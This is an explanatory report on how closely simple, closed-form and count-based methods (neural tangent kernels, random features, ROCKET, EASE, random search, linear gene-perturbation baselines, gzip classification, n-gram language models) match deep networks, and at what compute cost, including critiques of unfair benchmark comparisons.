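### Exact kernels

Infinitely many random features amount to a kernel, so one can skip the random draws and compute the kernel of an infinitely wide network directly. Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that a network trained by gradient descent in every layer also matches a kernel machine, if it is wide enough and starts from suitably scaled weights. This happens because each weight moves very little during training. They called the corresponding kernel the neural tangent kernel.

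*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora and colleagues, 2019) showed how to compute this kernel exactly for convolutional networks. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 77%, ten points above earlier kernels of this type and six points below the matching network of ordinary width. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) raised this to 89%, level with AlexNet, by feeding the kernel random patches in the style of Coates and colleagues and building in some tolerance for small image shifts. The best kernel in that paper corresponds to a network in which only the last layer learns, so it is a true random-feature method with infinitely many features.

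In *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*, Shankar, Fang and colleagues (2020) got 90% accuracy from a kernel modelled on a simple convolutional network. The network itself got 93% when trained with mirrored copies of the images as its only extra data, and 96% with more kinds of altered images. A kernel machine can't easily use so many extra images, because doubling the number of examples quadruples the size of its table of similarities between them.

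Closed-form methods come within a few points of a trained network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they take far more compute. The largest kernel tables that Shankar and colleagues studied took about 1,000 hours on a GPU. Xu, Kelly and Malamud (2023) cite this figure in *A Simple Algorithm For Scaling Up Kernel Methods* as a reason to look for a method that needs less compute. The kernel takes nearly a million times as long as Jordan's 94% recipe, although the chips differ.

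Solving the equation for 50,000 images takes about 4 × 10^13 FLOP, a ninth of Jordan's total. Almost all the time goes into filling the table, which has 1.25 billion distinct pairs of images. For each pair, the program compares positions in one image with positions in the other, and repeats this for every layer of the imagined network. A closed-form fit saves compute only if its features take little compute to calculate.

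### More data widens the gap

Xu and colleagues passed each image through a small convolutional network with random weights, then through a very wide random layer, and fitted the last layer in closed form on a laptop. They compared this model with ResNet-34, a standard deep network, on training sets of different sizes.

| CIFAR-10 training images | Random features | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.5% | 14.6% |
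| 1,280 | 51.1% | 49.1% |
| 5,120 | 58.3% | 56.0% |
| 10,240 | 62.2% | 63.2% |
| 50,000 | 68.6% | 75.3% |

With few images, random features win. They lose their lead at around 10,000 images and then fall steadily behind. (The random-feature column gives the best of several values of the ridge penalty, which flatters it a little.)

ResNet-34 improves faster with more data than random features do. Between 2,560 and 50,000 images, its error falls roughly as the number of images to the power −0.25, compared with −0.13 for random features. At these rates, halving the error would take about 16 times as many images for ResNet-34 and 240 times as many for random features. This is a bend in the curve, in the sense used earlier, so no fixed multiple of data makes up for leaving the features untrained. These estimates come from one kind of random feature and one network, and neither method's error follows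 a power law exactly.

ResNet-34 also did badly here, scoring 75.3% on the full data set. Coates and Ng got a higher score from random patches, and similar networks reach well over 90% with a good training recipe. The gap on the full data set would be much larger if the comparison used a well-trained network.

### What fixed features cannot learn

In *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019), Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir gave a mathematical reason why random features can fall short of a trained network. Their target was very simple: a single unit that outputs a weighted sum of its d independent, normally distributed inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. They proved that, for some choices of the unit's weights, random features cannot approximate it to within a small fixed error unless the number of features or the size of their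 output weights grows exponentially with d. Gradient descent can learn such a unit without exponential resources.

The proof relies on the enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions in a high-dimensional space. A function can oscillate rapidly as the input moves along one such direction, w. For nearly every possible w, features drawn independently of w have almost no correlation with this function, so no combination of them with moderate weights can reproduce it. But a sum of a moderate number of units that all point along w can reproduce it. If random features could reproduce each of those units, they could also reproduce the sum, so there must be at least one unit they cannot reproduce.

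This is a worst case, because the difficult unit has weights that grow with d, which gives it a very sharp kink. For a gentler unit and a fixed tolerance, the number of features needs to grow only as a power of d. Images are also very different from independent random numbers, and the MNIST results show that random features can do well on some of them.

In *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020), Behrooz Ghorbani, Song Mei and colleagues study a model in which the right answer depends on only a few directions in the input. Suppose the input has 100 dimensions and the answer is a degree-three polynomial in 10 of them. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, a kernel machine needs on the order of 100³, or a million, examples. A method that first finds the 10 relevant directions then needs on the order of 10³, or a thousand. These figures leave out constant factors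 and assume that a trained network does find the directions.

The kernel's disadvantage shrinks, and can almost disappear, if the inputs vary much more along the relevant directions than along the others. Ghorbani and colleagues suspected that ordinary images have this property. To test this, they added noise to the fine detail of images, which spreads the variation over more directions. The accuracy of kernels fell much further than that of trained networks.

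This fits the results above fairly well. Images of centred white digits on a black background vary mostly in the shape of the strokes, which also determines the class. In colour photographs, the background, the lighting and the object's position all vary without changing the class. McDonnell and Vladusich found that their classifier was up to 20 percentage points more accurate on CIFAR-10's training images than on its test images, a sign that it had too few examples for the number of directions it was using. They thought training the filters was the most likely remedy.

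The model may also explain why cropping, small patches and pooling help so much. With each of them, the designer chooses in advance some of the directions to ignore, which gradient descent would otherwise have to learn.

### Kernels that learn their features

A fixed kernel can't learn which directions matter, but this doesn't mean that only a deep network can. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues introduced the Recursive Feature Machine in 2024, a kernel machine that finds the relevant directions for itself. It starts by treating all directions equally and then repeats two steps:

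1. Fit the kernel machine in closed form.
2. At each training example, compute the gradient of the prediction with respect to the input. Multiply each gradient by its own transpose, average the resulting tables over all the examples, and use a power of the average (commonly the square root) to rescale the inputs for the next fit.

The averaged table is called the average gradient outer product. Its entries are large for directions in which a small change to the input alters the prediction, and near zero for directions that make no difference. Rescaling therefore stretches the directions that affect the prediction and shrinks the others. *xRFM* (2025) compares the procedure to a supervised form of principal component analysis, because it finds the directions in which the prediction varies most, whereas ordinary principal component analysis finds those in which the data vary most. The gradients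 come directly from the kernel's formula, so there are no layers to work back through.

Trained networks appear to do something similar. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) reports that Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that a network's average gradient outer product correlates strongly with a table computed from its weights throughout training. If so, backpropagation is one of several ways to find useful directions.

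*Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) supports this with a proof for targets that depend on only a few input directions, as in the model of Ghorbani and colleagues. The first kernel fit captures mainly the simplest part of the target, but its gradients identify all the relevant directions, so one round of rescaling is enough to amplify them. This removes much of the disadvantage of fixed features in that model.

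Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026) analysed a simpler, linear version in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*. With n examples and d dimensions, the error in the learned table of directions falls as √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many examples. For a given error, the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. Ordinary linear regression needs about as many, so the result is better evidence that the procedure is stable than that it beats simpler methods. Cheng and colleagues also tried the procedure on text and on measurements of gene activity in single cells.

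Recursive Feature Machines still do worse than networks on some tasks. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) proposes a modified version to close a remaining gap on mathematical tasks with corrupted training data. The theory above also assumes that the target depends on a few directions, which are the same for every input. In photographs, the pixels that matter depend on where the object is, so one rescaling of the whole image is unlikely to be enough without patches or convolution.

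Learning features this way also takes much more compute than one closed-form fit. With an ordinary kernel on CIFAR-10's raw pixels, each round would take roughly 2 × 10^14 FLOP, mostly for the gradients. Five rounds would take about 10^15 FLOP, not far below the 1.4 × 10^15 of Jordan's 95% recipe.

Memory becomes a problem sooner than compute does. *DANCE* (2026), which uses these machines to estimate uncertainty, notes that the closed-form fit is generally fast for data sets of under 70,000 examples. With 70,000 examples, the table of similarities has 4.9 billion entries and needs about 20 gigabytes at four bytes each. For ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, it would need nearly six terabytes.

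## In which other fields do simple baselines match deep networks?

Random features do much worse than trained networks on colour photographs, but they have roughly matched them on time series (sequences of measurements, such as heartbeat traces). Simple methods have also roughly matched deep networks at recommending films, controlling simulated robots, predicting the effects of switching genes on or off, and classifying text. How reliable these results are depends partly on how researchers ran the comparisons, and in one well-known case a scoring choice produced much of the result.

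### Time series

*ROCKET* (Dempster, Petitjean and Webb, 2019) slides 10,000 small random filters along each time series. Each filter has 7, 9 or 11 random weights and a random spacing between the points it covers, so some filters respond to fast changes and others to slow ones. For each filter, the method keeps the highest response and the share of positions where the response is positive. It then fits a linear classifier to these 20,000 features, in closed form except on very large data sets.

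On 85 standard data sets, ROCKET ranked slightly better on average than InceptionTime, a group of five deep networks, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. ROCKET took 1 hour 50 minutes to train and test on all 85, using single processor cores. InceptionTime took more than six days, about 80 times as long, on graphics chips that do far more operations per second.

Dempster and colleagues designed ROCKET using 40 of the 85 data sets. On the other 45, TS-CHIEF, a method based on decision trees, ranked ahead of ROCKET, though again not significantly. The result therefore doesn't seem to come from fitting the design to the test.

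The randomness of ROCKET's filters matters little. According to *HYDRA* (2022), a successor called MiniRocket uses fixed filters, gets essentially the same accuracy and runs much faster. Another successor, MultiRocket, was at that time less accurate only than HIVE-COTE 2, a large combination of classifiers. *MINIROCKET* (2020) credits ROCKET's accuracy mainly to the varied spacing and the share of positive responses. As with random patches on CIFAR-10, most of the benefit came from the design around the weights.

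The 85 training sets are small, with at most 8,926 series each, and Dempster and colleagues suggest that good filters may be hard to learn from so few examples. ROCKET also learned from a million satellite series in 75 minutes, using at most about 8 × 10^12 FLOP for the filters. InceptionTime had no results at that size, so we can't tell whether a trained network would do better there, as ResNet-34 did on CIFAR-10.

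### Recommendation

*Embarrassingly Shallow Autoencoders for Sparse Data* (Steck, 2019) introduced a linear recommender called EASE. Its input is a table X with a row for each user and a column for each item, with a 1 wherever the user has watched or played the item. EASE learns a table B of weights between items, and scores a new item for a user by adding up the weights to it from every item the user has already watched or played.

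The fit chooses B so that XB reproduces X as closely as possible, with a ridge penalty λ. Left alone, it would let each item predict itself, so Steck fixed those weights at zero. The solution is

P = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹, and B_ij = −P_ij / P_jj for i ≠ j.

The main competing model was Mult-VAE, an autoencoder, which is a type of network that passes its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and are higher when the items a user chose appear near the top of a list of 100.

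| Data | Most popular items | EASE | Mult-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 0.191 | 0.420 | 0.426 |
| Netflix (films) | 0.159 | 0.393 | 0.386 |
| Million Song Data | 0.058 | 0.389 | 0.316 |

On MovieLens, EASE achieved 97% of Mult-VAE's improvement over recommending popular films. It did better than Mult-VAE on the Netflix and song data. With 16 virtual processors, training took under two minutes on Netflix and under 20 minutes on the songs. The matrix inversions need about 1.1 × 10^13 FLOP for Netflix and 1.4 × 10^14 for the songs. Steck gives no training times for Mult-VAE, so how much compute EASE saves is unknown.

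EASE has a simple structure but many weights. With 41,140 songs it has 1.7 billion, compared with about 50 million in Mult-VAE. Steck suspects that the flexibility of so many weights helps with songs, where personal taste matters more than popularity. About 60% of the weights are negative, meaning that liking one item counts against another, and setting those weights to zero lowered accuracy on all three datasets.

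EASE remains a common reference point. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) still describes it as often more accurate than deep learning methods. Mallea, Nebot and Mugica (2026) beat it on well-known benchmarks in *Alternatives to Shallow Autoencoders for Collaborative Filtering*, but with another shallow model, which adds information about similarities between users.

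### Simulated robots

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Its policy is the rule that turns the robot's current state, such as the positions and speeds of its joints, into an action. Deep methods use a neural network as the policy. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, used a single table of weights and improved it as follows:

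1. Draw several random changes to the weights.
2. For each change, run the robot once with the change added and once with it subtracted.
3. Keep the changes that led to the highest rewards, and move the weights towards the better version of each, in proportion to the difference in reward.

The method also puts the state variables on a common scale and adjusts the step size to the spread of the rewards. Searching over weights can be much easier than trying random actions. *Exploration in Action Space* (2020) gives an example in which the search over weights has 17 dimensions and the search over actions has 6,000.

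Mania and colleagues compared their method with soft actor-critic, then a leading deep method, after equal numbers of simulation steps.

| Simulated robot | Random search | Soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,306 | about 3,000 |
| Walker2d | 4,205 | about 3,500 |
| Ant | 2,072 | about 2,500 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,024 | about 11,500 |

The deep method's rewards are approximate because Mania and colleagues read them off published graphs. The simple method matched the deep one on most of the tasks, and each earned the higher reward on two, but on HalfCheetah the deep method earned more than twice as much.

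On a simulated humanoid, the search reached a reward of 6,000 within 21 minutes in half of 100 runs, using 48 processors, or about 17 processor-hours. Evolution Strategies, a similar search over a neural network's weights, took about 10 minutes on 1,440 processors, or 240 processor-hours. TRPO, a standard deep method, took about a day.

This reward includes a bonus for not falling over. A humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps earns almost 5,000, yet earlier papers had used targets of 2,500 and 5,280 to judge whether a method could make it walk. Random search also tended to learn to stand still, so Mania and colleagues removed the bonus during training and restored it for scoring. Competing methods may have been trained without this adjustment.

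### Gene perturbations

Biologists can raise or lower the activity of a gene and measure how the activity of other genes changes. They can't test every combination of genes, so several groups have built foundation models to predict the effects of the rest. These models are large networks pretrained on measurements from millions of cells.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep models. The first test used cells in which researchers had activated either one of 100 single genes or one of 124 pairs of genes. The models were trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other half. The baseline added the two single-gene effects on a logarithmic scale, without using any data on pairs. Every deep model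 had a substantially larger error than this baseline.

The next test was to predict the effects of perturbing genes that were not perturbed in the training data. No deep model consistently beat a linear model, or even a prediction that averaged all the perturbations in the training data. The best method was a linear model that had learned its description of each perturbation from experiments on another type of cell. Pretraining on ordinary cell measurements barely helped, so the type of pretraining data mattered more than the size of the model.

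Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check their code, so careless use of the models is a less likely explanation. But the study limited fine-tuning to three days, and all four data sets came from cancer cell lines. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) also found that a simple baseline beat the best deep models.

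Critics blamed the metrics. Most perturbations strongly affect only a few genes, so a model can get a low average error over all genes by predicting the average response for every perturbation. *Diversity by Design* (2025) argues that training on this error also pushes models towards this prediction, and proposes giving more weight to the genes that respond.

A common alternative is to correlate the predicted and observed changes from untreated cells. This has a similar flaw, described in workshop slides from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL, 2025). Perturbed cells share some differences from untreated ones whichever gene was altered, so predicting the average perturbed cell again scores well. Viñas Torné and colleagues designed *Systema* to correct for those shared differences. They found that two simple averages performed about as well as three established deep models on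 ten data sets.

Miller and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for the deep models in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. They tested on 14 data sets whether each of 13 metrics could distinguish a prediction known to be good from one known to be uninformative. Common metrics often failed. On the metrics that passed, deep models beat the average, no-change and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive one.

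Whether a model beats a simple baseline can depend on the metric. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), a model predicted the main direction of the response in simulated cells fairly accurately, with a correlation of 0.70, but its error over all genes was higher than the error from predicting the average.

Simple methods also keep improving. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) describes a linear method, COMPASS, that outperformed three deep models, GEARS, scGPT and State, on cell lines absent from its training data. Lapierre, who entered a kernel ridge regression in a public contest, the Virtual Cell Challenge, reports in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge* that it came 38th overall out of more than 1,200 entries and first in correlation. Overall rank is weak evidence about biology, because some leading entrants had openly given their models names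 that referred to gaming the leaderboard.

Most of these metrics measure only the average shift across cells. *MRFlow* (2026) argues for also judging how well a model reproduces the whole population of cells, which simple averages can't do. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out" and recommends choosing metrics to fit the application. Deep models probably have an advantage in ranking responses, but there is little evidence yet that they have learned general rules for predicting new experiments.

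### Sorting text

*Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) presented fastText, which gives each word and each pair of adjacent words a short list of numbers, averages these lists over the text, and feeds the average to a linear classifier. It learns the numbers and the classifier by gradient descent. With ten numbers per word, fastText averaged 84.3% accuracy on eight data sets, compared with 84.9% for a very deep convolutional network. One pass over the largest data sets took about 10 seconds on a CPU, while the deepest version of the network took seven hours on a GPU.

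The two sets of Amazon reviews took longest to train on, and the network's lead was largest on one of them, at 2.8 points. Joulin and colleagues doubted that simple tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, were a good test of deep networks.

Pretraining later gave networks a clearer lead. BERT, a network pretrained on billions of tokens, scored 94.4% on a news data set, compared with 92.5% for fastText, and 76.8% on questions from Yahoo Answers, compared with 72.3%. The BERT scores come from *“Low-Resource” Text Classification* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method that uses no training.

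They used gzip, a standard program for compressing files. If two texts share many phrases, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. Writing C(x) for the compressed length of x, the distance between two texts is

[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

The method finds the two training texts nearest to a new one and uses their labels to classify it. Jiang and colleagues reported that it beat BERT on all five data sets in languages or scripts that BERT had not been pretrained on.

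With two neighbours, any disagreement is a tie. The scoring code counted a tie as correct if either label was right, although a real user wouldn't know which one to choose. Ken Schutte pointed this out, according to Sinai (2023). *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification* (Opitz, 2023) recalculated the scores as if ties were broken at random and added two simpler methods.

| Method | Kinyarwanda | Kirundi | Swahili | Mean of seven sets |
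|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, favourable ties | 89.1% | 90.5% | 92.7% | 82.0% |
| gzip, random ties | 82.8% | 80.7% | 84.2% | 73.0% |
| Share of words in common, random ties | 82.5% | 84.0% | 83.4% | 74.4% |
| Trained classifier on word counts | 88.9% | 89.9% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| BERT | 83.8% | 87.9% | 89.7% | 88.1% |

The correction removes gzip's lead over BERT on all three news sets. A fourth set, in Filipino, had identical training and test data because of a bug in its loading script, as selfhwa reported in *Test data split maybe wrong?*. In *gzip+kNN*, the first author, replying as bazingagin, agreed that the comparison was unfair but said the scoring was a documented choice, not a bug. With ties broken at random, gzip still came first on the fifth set, Chinese news in Latin script.

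The method is also slow, because it compresses every new text together with every training text. With 100 training examples per class on an encyclopedia data set, gzip took almost 16 hours to label the test texts and got 74.8% right. The word-count classifier got 93.6% right in about two seconds, not counting its training time. The simple baseline that nearly matched BERT was an old one that the original claim had largely overshadowed.

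### Why simple methods keep up

Some of these problems are close to linear. Only about 4% of the gene measurements in the pair experiment differed detectably from the sum of the two single effects, so modelling interactions could do little to improve a network's predictions. Many topics have their own vocabulary, so word counts identify them without word order. Recommendations can rely heavily on which items the same people choose, and EASE's XᵀX is a table of how many people chose each pair of items.

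Small, noisy data sets also favour simple methods, which are less prone to overfitting. Cell measurements are noisy, and the pair experiment had only 162 perturbations to learn from. Viewing records are noisy too, since a user may never have seen an item they didn't choose.

Simple methods can also match deep networks because the metric doesn't measure what the deep model adds. An average over all genes hides a correct prediction about the few that respond, and a bonus for staying upright rewards standing still as if it were progress towards walking. In such cases a tie doesn't show that the extra computation achieved nothing, and a better metric could reveal a difference.

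### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison between a simple baseline and a deep network requires tuning both equally well. On one set of news articles in 52 classes, Jiang and colleagues reported 57.1% for fastText and 87.4% for logistic regression on word counts. A gap that large between two linear methods suggests that fastText was poorly set up, so beating it there means little. Mania and colleagues chose their settings on the same three random starts they used for the main comparison, which favours their search method. When they then tried 100 new starts, it succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% on Walker2d.

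The methods should also learn from the same data, or the comparison should report the difference. BERT has 109 million parameters, so pretraining it takes about 6.5 × 10^17 FLOP per billion tokens. Counting only fine-tuning leaves this compute out. Someone who downloads BERT doesn't have to pretrain it again, but a group building the first foundation model for a new kind of data has to do its own pretraining. Reporting pretraining and fine-tuning compute separately covers both situations.

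A comparison of simple baselines with deep networks should include a strong small network. Otherwise, the baseline may save compute just because the deep network is oversized, as with the digit classifier that needed more compute than LeNet-5. *PerturBench* (2024) criticises an earlier gene comparison for lacking strong deep baselines. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* includes both a linear regression and small neural networks, which helps separate the benefit of non-linearity from the benefit of size.

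The right simple baseline depends on the task. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* recommends summing the known single effects to predict a combination, and predicting the training average or no change when effects are small. Comparison with a ridge regression can test whether a non-linear model improves predictions. Repeating the experiment gives an upper reference point, because a model can't be expected to predict a noisy measurement much better than a second measurement does.

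## How much of language modelling can be done by counting words?

A classifier trained on word counts sorted texts about as well as BERT. An n-gram model also uses counts, but to predict the next word. It predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, based on how often each sequence of n words (an n-gram) occurred in its training text. The idea goes back to the mathematician Andrey Markov, who in 1913 classified 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* as vowels or consonants to see how well one or two letters predicted the next.

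### From counts to probabilities

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain the method with a training text of three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". Their model is a bigram model, which looks back only one word. "I" occurs three times and "am" follows it twice, so after "I" the model gives "am" a probability of 2/3. In general,

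P(next word | previous word) = count(previous word, next word) / count(previous word).

The start and end of a sentence count as extra words. Two of the three sentences start with "I", "am" follows "I" two-thirds of the time, "Sam" follows "am" half the time, and the sentence ends after "Sam" half the time. The probability of "I am Sam" is therefore 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/9.

"I like ham" gets a probability of zero, because "like" never follows "I" in the training text. A single unseen pair like this makes the probability of the whole test text zero and its perplexity infinite. Collecting more text doesn't solve the problem, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words, but their vocabulary of 29,066 words allows about 7 × 10^17 four-word sequences.

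*N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (Chelba, Norouzi and Bengio, 2017) measures the overlap between the training and test text of the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text with about a million training words. The training text contains 81% of the word pairs in the test text, but only 42% of the three-word sequences and 8.6% of the five-word sequences.

Smoothing takes some probability from sequences that occurred and gives it to sequences that didn't. The simplest way is to add one to every count. The toy text has ten different words plus the end marker, so this raises the total count after "I" from 3 to 14. The probability of "like" after "I" rises from 0 to 1/14, while that of "am" falls from 2/3 to 3/14. Adding one usually moves too much probability to unseen sequences. In a real collection of restaurant queries, it cut the probability of "to" after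 "want" from 0.66 to 0.26.

Better methods make use of shorter sequences. Backoff turns to a shorter sequence only when the longer one has a count of zero. Interpolation always mixes the estimates from several lengths, with weights chosen on separate text. Kneser–Ney smoothing, the standard baseline since around 2000, subtracts a little from every count and gives the freed probability mainly to words that follow many different words. "Francisco" may be common in a newspaper, but it nearly always follows "San", so it's a poor guess anywhere else.

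### The cost of a table

Training an n-gram model takes one pass over the text to count sequences, plus a short calculation for smoothing. It doesn't use gradient descent, but the table of counts is large. In *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013) released a test based on about 0.8 billion words of news. Their Kneser–Ney 5-gram model stored 1.1 billion n-grams and took three hours to train on 100 processors.

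Stupid backoff, a cruder method than Kneser–Ney, took 80 processor-hours instead of 300, but its perplexity was 87.9 instead of 67.6. Shrinking the Kneser–Ney model's table to 15 million n-grams raised its perplexity to 243.2.

FLOP is a poor measure of this work. Counting word sequences of five different lengths in a text of 0.8 billion words takes about 4 billion additions, which one processor core can do in seconds. Most of the 300 processor-hours were probably spent sorting, moving and storing the counts, so machine time is a fairer basis for comparison.

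### Counts against networks

Two kinds of network have competed with n-gram models. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. The LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what the summary keeps. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, instead lets each position draw directly on all the earlier ones.

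The base-2 logarithm of perplexity is the loss in bits per word, which is the average number of bits needed to record each word with the best code based on the model's predictions. The first two trained models in the table come from Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, and the third comes from *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016). The Penn Treebank results come from *Advancing State of the Art in Language Modeling* (2023).

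| Test set | Model | Perplexity | Bits per word | Machine time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Billion Word | All words equally likely | 793,471 | 19.60 | none |
| | Kneser–Ney 5-gram | 67.6 | 6.08 | 300 processor-hours |
| | Recurrent network with n-gram features | 51.3 | 5.68 | 5,760 processor-hours |
| | LSTM | 30.0 | 4.91 | about 16,000 GPU-hours |
| Penn Treebank | All words equally likely | 10,000 | 13.29 | none |
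| | Kneser–Ney 5-gram | 141.5 | 7.14 | unknown |
| | Transformer-XL | 55.4 | 5.79 | unknown |
| | LSTM | 52.4 | 5.71 | unknown |

The LSTM for the One Billion Word benchmark trained for three weeks on 32 GPUs. If the GPUs ran at a third of their peak speed, that took roughly 8 × 10^19 FLOP. Perplexity was 35 after five days, 32.5 after ten and 30.0 after three weeks, so each of the last two doublings of training time lowered the loss by only about 0.11 bits per word. A smaller LSTM had beaten the previous record perplexity of 51.3 within two hours of training.

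### What share of the improvement comes from counting

On the One Billion Word test, the 5-gram model needs 13.5 fewer bits per word than uniform guessing, and the LSTM needs 14.7 fewer. Counting therefore achieves 92% of the LSTM's improvement. On the Penn Treebank, it achieves 81%.

Much of this improvement requires no context. Jurafsky and Martin's chart of word frequencies gives "the" a probability of 0.06 and "polyphonic" 0.0000018, while uniform guessing would give both the same probability. They also trained three models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. The model that used only single-word frequencies had a perplexity of 962, or 9.9 bits per word. The model that also used the previous word needed 7.4 bits, and the one that used the previous two words needed 6.8.

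The Penn Treebank text comes from the same newspaper, so 962 is a rough starting point for that benchmark and an even rougher one for the One Billion Word test.

| Starting point | Share on One Billion Word | Share on Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| All words equally likely | 92% | 81% |
| Single-word frequencies (estimate) | 77% | 66% |

The estimates depend on the vocabulary. The true starting perplexity is probably lower than 962 for the Penn Treebank, which has a small vocabulary, and higher for the One Billion Word test, which has a very large one. With starting perplexities of 600 and 2,000, counting would account for 59% of the improvement from using context on the Penn Treebank and 81% on the One Billion Word test, still more than half on both.

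The remaining gap of 1.17 bits per word on the One Billion Word test means that the LSTM gives each word, on average, 2.25 times the probability that the 5-gram model gives it. Over a typical 20-word sentence, this compounds to a probability about 11 million times higher.

As with the digit classifier, the result depends on which network is used for comparison. In *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing* (2020), four small transformers trained on the Penn Treebank alone had perplexities of 118 to 120, much worse than the 85 to 89 of similar LSTMs. The 5-gram model captures 96% of the best transformer's improvement over uniform guessing. On the One Billion Word test, Jozefowicz and colleagues got a perplexity of 23.7 by combining ten LSTMs with a more flexible count model, which lowers the 5-gram's share from 92% to 90%. Transformers have since taken the record, according to *H-Transformer-1D*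 (2021), so the share has probably fallen further.

The One Billion Word test also doesn't measure part of what networks can do, because its sentences are in random order and a model gains nothing from remembering earlier ones. On WikiText-103, which uses whole Wikipedia articles, *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) reports a perplexity of 45.7 for an LSTM and 18.65 for a transformer. That gap of 1.3 bits per word is a little larger than the gap between the 5-gram model and the LSTM on the One Billion Word test.

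The test is also not a good way to place today's models on the same scale. *No News is Good News* (Ngo, Araújo and colleagues, 2021) found that the later a model's training text, the less suitable the test's 2011 news articles are for evaluating it.

### Why networks do better

Chelba, Norouzi and Bengio compared counting with a network given the same number of words. They restricted LSTMs to the last 4, 8 or 12 words and tested them against the count-based Kneser–Ney model.

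| Context on One Billion Word | Kneser–Ney | Two-layer LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 4 words | 68 | 68 |
| 8 words | not tested | 51 |
| 12 words | not tested | 46 |
| Unlimited | not possible | 43 |

With four words of context and plenty of data, the network had no advantage. All of its gain came from longer contexts, which a table of counts handles badly. *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (2014) reports that extending the Kneser–Ney model from five words to eight lowered its perplexity only from 67.6 to 62.9, or 0.10 bits per word. Most eight-word sequences in a new text do not appear in the training data, so the model usually has to fall back on shorter ones.

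A network doesn't need an exact match, because it represents each word as a list of numbers, and words used in similar ways get similar lists. Training on "the cat slept on the sofa" can therefore help it predict "the dog slept on the chair", even if that sentence never appeared in training. This also helps when data is scarce. On the much smaller Penn Treebank, an LSTM restricted to four words had a perplexity of 103, compared with 143 for the Kneser–Ney model. That difference is about 60% of the full LSTM's advantage there.

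Counting does better than neural networks when sequences have no similarities that a network could use. In *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024), transformers did worse than counting at learning artificial languages with arbitrary next-symbol probabilities. In real text, many sequences share patterns, which helps explain why networks do so much better on it.

### How often simple rules match a transformer

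A network could reach a lower loss than an n-gram model and still make mostly the same predictions. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested how often the two agree. He trained one transformer on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and a larger one on Wikipedia. He then tried to match each transformer's predictions with rules based on counts from its training text.

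For each of the last seven tokens, a rule either keeps the token, drops it, or lets any token stand in its place. This gives 378 distinct rules. For "Roxy loved to", the best rule kept the full stop before the name, let any token replace the name, and kept "loved to". Both the rule and the transformer predicted "play", although the story continued with "climb".

For every prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities came closest to the transformer's.

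| How the rule was chosen | Same top token on TinyStories | Same top token on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed backoff rule | 57% | 44% |
| Best rule using an unbroken run of recent tokens | 65% | 53% |
| Best of all the rules | 79% | 68% |

The 79% and 68% agreement doesn't show that a count model could replace the transformer, because picking the best rule requires already knowing the transformer's prediction. The fixed rule doesn't use that prediction, and its agreement is much lower. Nguyen accordingly says his rules describe the predictions rather than explain them. With so many rules to choose from, some agreement is also likely by chance, but chance doesn't explain all of it, since the selected rule's full probabilities moved closer to the transformer's as he added rules.

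Agreement with the best rules is also different from accuracy. The TinyStories transformer predicted the actual next token 70% of the time, and the Wikipedia one 55%. Prediction can also improve a lot while agreement barely changes. On Wikipedia, a model with nine times as many parameters had a loss of 2.26 nats per token instead of 2.63, but its agreement with the best rules stayed at about 64 to 65% (by a slightly different measure of closeness).

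Early in training, the transformer's predictions moved closer to rules of every length. Later they moved away from rules that use four tokens or fewer, while still getting closer to rules that use six or seven. Nguyen describes this as a natural curriculum in which complex rules gradually replace simple ones.

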